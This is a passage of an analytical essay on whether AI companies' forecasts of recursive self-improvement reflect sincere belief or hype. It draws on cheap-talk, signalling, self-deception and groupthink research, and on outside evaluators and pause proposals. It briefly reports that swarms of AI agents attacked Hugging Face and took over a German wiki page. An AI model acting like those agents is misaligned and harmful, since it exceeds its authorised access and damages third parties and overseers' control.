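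exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, its perplexity falls to 2. Under the proposal, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can teach a model to write software or run experiments without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore keep building better coding agents, the systems that matter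 most for RSI.

Kaplan's criticism can be right and also suit Anthropic, which would prefer not to let a competitor choose the measure. Publishing figures makes it less likely that he was only stalling, because rivals can now use them. Altman and Brockman's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions until a limit restricts what the company wants to do. Their proposal would be stronger evidence if OpenAI stopped at a limit before its rivals had accepted one.

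### Letting outsiders in

Amodei let in outside evaluators, the only step of his September plan that he took alone. ABC News reported that Anthropic promised them desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops, and that they would check its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei said the evaluators had started work by late November.

The promise was risky because evaluators could find something embarrassing or leak a valuable method. But Altman quickly promised the same, and Amodei noted that a White House accord had since encouraged the whole industry to follow. This left Anthropic little worse off than its competitors. The promise may even help it hire. Amodei wrote that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. He presented this as a way to spread good practices, and it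 probably is one. But a safety measure can attract researchers whether or not a company's leaders care about safety, so the promise is equally consistent with sincere concern and competitive motives.

The companies have been more willing to show evidence to a few outsiders than to publish it. Anthropic gave METR months of access, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack on the same day that two independent firms published theirs, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. According to Kahn, evidence emerged about a week later that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, which the company had failed to disclose.

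Anthropic's redactions are more consistent with guarding its lead than with only wanting attention. OpenAI's silence about the wiki is different, because the incident was embarrassing and the silence didn't protect any research method.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors in the United States can order a bank to change its behaviour, but they keep most of their findings confidential. An evaluator who works at Anthropic by invitation can't give orders, so their influence depends largely on what they may publish without the company's permission.

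## Whether sincere belief and hype can be told apart

Evaluators inside a company can check what its models do, but not what its leaders believe. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, in which one person must decide whether to believe another who knows more and may gain by misleading them.

### When talk is informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it doesn't directly leave the speaker worse off. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such statements can still be informative, because listeners act on them and the speaker cares what the listeners do. In their example, Sally knows her own ability, and an employer must give her a demanding job or an easy one. The employer can believe what she says about her ability if she would be unhappy in a job that didn't match it, because she then has no reason to lie. But if she wants the demanding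 job regardless of her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

Most speakers are somewhere between these extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and that talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

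For example, suppose a company's progress towards full RSI is a number from 0 to 100, and investors consider every value equally likely. The company wants them to believe a figure 10 points above the truth, but not much higher, because it would then have to deliver results it can't produce. If it announced exact figures, investors would subtract 10, so it would add another 10, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

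But the company can credibly say "far" when the truth is below 30 and "near" when it is above. Investors will estimate 15 if they hear "far" and 65 if they hear "near", the midpoints of the two ranges. A company at exactly 30 wants them to believe 40, which is halfway between the two estimates, so it prefers to say "far" below 30 and "near" above. If the company instead wanted investors to overestimate by 25 points, the border would fall to zero. The company would then say "near" whatever the truth, so investors would learn nothing.

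Farrell and Rabin think people start from the usual meaning of a speaker's words and then ask why the speaker would want to be believed. A reader could instead ignore everything that developers publish. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rationality, but they think it is a poor description of how people listen.

### When actions reveal more

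*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can't tell productive workers from less productive ones but can see how much education they have. Productive workers are worth 2 to the employer and the others are worth 1. A unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and a less productive one 1, and it doesn't make either better at the job.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without studying. A less productive worker who studies keeps only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than 1. The employer can infer productivity from education because education is more expensive for less productive workers. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing however expensive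 education was.

A blog post does not show whether a company believes what it says, because writing one takes a few weeks of staff time either way. Anthropic's June 2026 offer of a conditional pause does not show this either. The company did not answer Scientific American's questions about how such a pause would work.

A forecast with a date can damage the speaker's reputation if it proves wrong. Suppose a missed forecast would do $100 million of damage to a company's reputation. A leader who thinks the forecast has a 60% chance of coming true expects to lose $40 million by making it, while one who thinks it has a 10% chance expects to lose $90 million. If the forecast brings in $60 million, only the more confident leader will make it, but if it brings in $1 billion, both will. Spence noted that people who return to a market repeatedly may report accurately to build a reputation. Frontier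 developers do return to investors, but in 2026 a single share sale could bring in so much money that damage to their reputation might seem minor by comparison.

A binding pause, in which one company stops alone and can't restart early, would cost far more, but it might cost a believer more than a promoter. A leader who expects full RSI in 18 months thinks a pause could mean losing the whole market to a rival, while one who privately thinks it is decades away expects to lose only some sales. The believer therefore has more commercial reason to refuse, and would accept only if fear of the technology outweighed the loss. Accepting a binding pause would be strong evidence that a company feared RSI, but refusing one is poor evidence that it didn't expect RSI.

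### How far two acts move the odds

Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be a believer, which considers full RSI near and dangerous, or a pure promoter, which wants only attention. As in the earlier examples, each act by the company multiplies the odds that it is a believer by P(act | believer) / P(act | promoter).

First the company publishes an essay warning about recursive self-improvement. A believer would do this 90% of the time and a promoter 80% of the time, so the odds that the company is a believer rise from 1 to 1.125, or from a 50% chance to 53%.

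Suppose the company then stops training new models for a year, while its competitors continue and with no way to restart early. If a believer would do this 20% of the time and a promoter 2% of the time, the odds that the company is a believer rise tenfold to 11.25 to 1, or a probability of 92%.

If the developer publishes the essay but doesn't pause, the outsider multiplies the odds of 1.125 by 0.80/0.98. The odds of sincere belief fall to 0.92, or a 48% chance, which is close to where the outsider started. Not pausing is only weak evidence against sincere belief, because most believers wouldn't pause either.

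Ten essays are only slightly better evidence of sincere belief than one, because a promoter who found that one essay attracted attention would probably write nine more. If each essay were independent evidence, ten would raise the odds of sincere belief to about 3.2 to 1.

### How incentives can create belief

Someone paid to persuade others may come to believe the message, and would then pass any test of sincerity. The example excludes this case by assuming that believers and promoters are different people.

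Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this in a Munich laboratory. They gave 288 people an intelligence test, then told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had done well. Before the meetings, each person estimated the chance of having scored in the top two of a group of four. The researchers paid for accurate estimates and promised to keep them confidential.

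People who expected to persuade others put their chance at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest. The true average had to be 50%, so both groups were overconfident. The 4.2-point difference was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out one unusual participant. But when they repeated the experiment with 400 new people, the difference was 6.4 points. Across both experiments it was 6.0 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations.

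Confidence also made people more persuasive. Before the meetings, the researchers gave each persuader a hint about their result that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some became more confident by chance. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised listeners' estimates by about 0.32 points. Roughly half of this effect came from the figure the persuaders stated, and the rest from how they came across. A founder who has come to believe a pitch may therefore raise more money than one who only recites it, though a one-sentence meeting in a laboratory is very different from a funding round.

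Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, looked for the same effect in experienced persuaders. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers assign sides at random, so any difference in belief between the sides must come from the assignment or from chance. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, then answered questions just before speaking, with a prize for accuracy.

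In one debate, on free movement in the European Union, debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of Britons surveyed saw the Schengen area as mostly a disadvantage for the UK. Across all the debates, the two sides' average estimates differed by about 7 percentage points, with each side's estimates favoring its own argument. Debaters also predicted whether their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, and the gap between the sides was about 6 points.

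Both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation, roughly a fifth of the average effect in laboratory studies. After debaters had heard the other side for an hour, the gap on facts narrowed to about 5 points, but the gap in confidence widened to about 8. Raising the accuracy prize from €5 to €50 made no significant difference. More experienced debaters distorted the facts less but were just as overconfident about their side.

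The effect on donations was weaker. When debaters divided money before the debate between a neutral charity and one connected with the topic, their assigned side made no significant difference to the split. Schwardmann and colleagues attributed this partly to a rushed question in the online competitions, since they did find an effect at the two held in person.

If both sides moved equally, the typical debater shifted by only three or four points. That is too small to turn a 10% estimate for full RSI by 2028 into Clark's 60%. But the debaters had spent only 15 minutes preparing their case, while the leaders of AI companies have made theirs for years with billions of dollars at stake. Neither experiment shows whether the effect keeps growing over years.

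These results also limit what outsiders can learn from private statements. The participants' estimates were biased even though they were confidential and honesty was rewarded. An anonymous interview can therefore show that an employee sincerely expects RSI without showing whether that expectation came from the evidence or from the job.

The debaters deceived themselves by spending their preparation time looking mainly for arguments on their own side, then judging the question by the arguments they had found. They didn't need to consciously believe a claim and its opposite at once, which the traditional account of self-deception seems to require, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*. A chief executive who spends every week explaining to investors why RSI is near could deceive themselves in the same way, without intending to mislead anyone.

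### How a whole company can be wrong

A company might correct such errors if its employees made different ones. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show when employees will instead reinforce one another's mistakes.

In the model, a group receives bad news about a shared project, and each member either accepts it or explains it away. Denial lets people feel hopeful while they wait for the outcome, but it also keeps them working on a project they should abandon. Each person's choice also depends on how their colleagues' denial affects them. If the project is still worth some effort, colleagues who ignore the bad news help the others, which makes the truth easier to face. If the project is now harmful, colleagues who carry on make the future worse, so the truth becomes more painful and each person has more reason to deny it too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

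Let q be the chance of good news, H the project's value after good news, L its value after bad news, and d the share of each person's outcome that depends on colleagues. If people value hope to a suitable degree, the same group with the same facts can settle into either realism or denial when

(1 − q)(H − L) < d(−L).

For example, let q be 0.8, H be 10 and L be −5, so the left side is 3. If three quarters of each person's outcome depends on colleagues, the right side is 3.75, and either realism or denial can persist. If only half depends on them, the right side is 2.5 and the condition fails. So groups are more prone to shared delusion when their members' outcomes depend more on one another.

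Bénabou also found that attitudes spread mainly from managers down to workers. Workers can lose their jobs if their manager refuses to face facts, while a manager suffers little harm if a worker does, so workers tend to adopt the manager's view of reality.

Frontier developers meet some of the conditions that Bénabou thinks make delusion more likely. Their technology is new and complex, it is usually profitable but carries some chance of disaster, and they pay staff partly in shares. He also expects delusion where people have few ways to leave, but AI researchers can easily find other jobs, though they may have to give up unvested shares.

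His model also explains only comforting beliefs. Expecting RSI soon can comfort someone who owns shares in the company, and so can confidence that the company will keep its AI under control, but expecting that AI may kill everyone is not comforting. The model could therefore help explain why a company overrated its progress or its safeguards, but not why it warned about extinction.

The 2008 financial crisis shows that such delusions can survive when people's own money is at stake. Bénabou notes that employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day, and so lost their savings along with their jobs. He also cites a study which found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than were property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. Someone who secretly expected a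 crash would probably not have bought a house then, so these managers seem to have been sincerely wrong about the market they knew best.

### Three difficult cases

An executive who gives full RSI a 50% chance by 2029 might tell a conference that it "will" arrive by then. Her statement would be hype, even though it exaggerates a sincere belief. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, explains why even speakers who would rather not lie might exaggerate. Listeners who expect exaggeration discount everything they hear, so someone who told the plain truth would seem to have achieved less than they had. In his model, nearly everyone therefore inflates their claims.

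By that reasoning, outsiders should discount the executive's claim without concluding that she is dishonest. But Kartik assumes that listeners know the speaker's incentives and how much to discount, and many headline readers don't. He also found that speakers with the most to report all make the strongest available claims. If every leading developer announces that RSI has begun, outsiders can't tell from the announcements which of them is furthest ahead.

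A promise may also come true when the executive who made it doubted it. Suppose he promises an automated AI researcher by March 2028 while privately giving it a 10% chance, and the company then builds one on time. His promise was still insincere. For outsiders who can't see his private estimate, the kept promise raises the odds that he was sincere only if executives who believe their promises know more than those who doubt them. If believers' promises came true half the time and doubters' a quarter of the time, a kept promise would double the odds of sincerity, but if both groups were guessing, it would leave the odds unchanged.

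When leaders disagree, the company may not have a single belief. Suppose five directors expect full RSI in 2027, 2028, 2031, 2035 and 2045, and the company sends the one who expects it in 2027 to speak at a conference because that director gives the most exciting talk. The public then hears a date four years earlier than the median director's, although nobody has lied. Outsiders would do better to ask what the person who approved the statement believed and what the person who controls the research budget believes. If Bénabou is right that views spread downwards, the chief executive's views will often matter most.

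### Does sincerity matter?

Sincerity arguably shouldn't matter when outsiders can check a claim directly. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut errors by a factor of 1,000 in its API, the interface through which other software uses Claude. Anyone with the error logs could check that figure without knowing whether the people who published it were sincere. Several critics of the company's June essay also disputed the forecast without questioning the company's honesty. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, took it for granted that Anthropic believed its forecast when he wrote, "I think it will be a longer journey than Anthropic expects".

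But outsiders can't check everything in this way. Anthropic's engineers also estimated that people working without AI would have needed four years to make those fixes. Logs can't show what would have happened without AI, so readers have to rely on the engineers' judgment and honesty. Readers also can't yet check a forecast for 2028 or the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's audit.

Sincerity matters even more for promises. A company may promise to stop if its safeguards fail, and the failure may come during its best sales year. If it made the promise only for attention, it would have a strong incentive to find an excuse, but if it feared the technology, it might keep its word.

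But sincerity isn't always reassuring. A promoter will probably abandon RSI when it stops attracting money, but a believer may carry on at a loss, convinced that everything depends on getting there first. Officials deciding how closely to supervise a company should want to know what its leaders believe, because that helps predict what they will do. A leader's sincerity adds little to good data on how close RSI is, because a sincere leader can be as wrong as the mortgage managers were.

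### Evidence that could still separate them

Executives' share sales would provide some evidence. An executive who expects their company to win a race to RSI has a reason to keep its shares, though anyone with most of their wealth in one company also has a good reason to sell some. Outsiders could allow for this by comparing AI executives with executives at other newly listed technology companies. If AI executives sold much faster while promising RSI within two years, their promises would look doubtful.

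A pay contract could meet Spence's condition more directly. Suppose an executive could give up $10 million of salary in return for $30 million if independent testers confirmed an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An executive who gave that a 60% chance would have an expected payout of $18 million, while one who gave it a 10% chance would have an expected payout of $3 million. Ignoring risk aversion, only an executive who put the chance above one third would accept. Accepting would show that the executive considered the target reasonably likely, but not that they feared RSI. The contract would also give the executive a new financial incentive to believe the target would be met.

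A company could copy the debating study to test whether incentives had created the belief. It could ask researchers for confidential forecasts, randomly choose some of the researchers to present the company's plans to investors, and ask everyone again a few months later. If the presenters had become more confident than colleagues who saw the same results, the presentations would probably be the cause.

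How a company responds to bad news would help distinguish a well-founded belief from a shared delusion. Bénabou recommends that organisations protect dissenters before bad news arrives, because afterwards nobody may want to listen. A developer could appoint someone to argue that RSI is far off, and record its internal forecasts every month alongside the latest test results. If disappointing results never led the developer to push its forecasts later, its leaders might still be sincere, but outsiders would have little reason to share their confidence.
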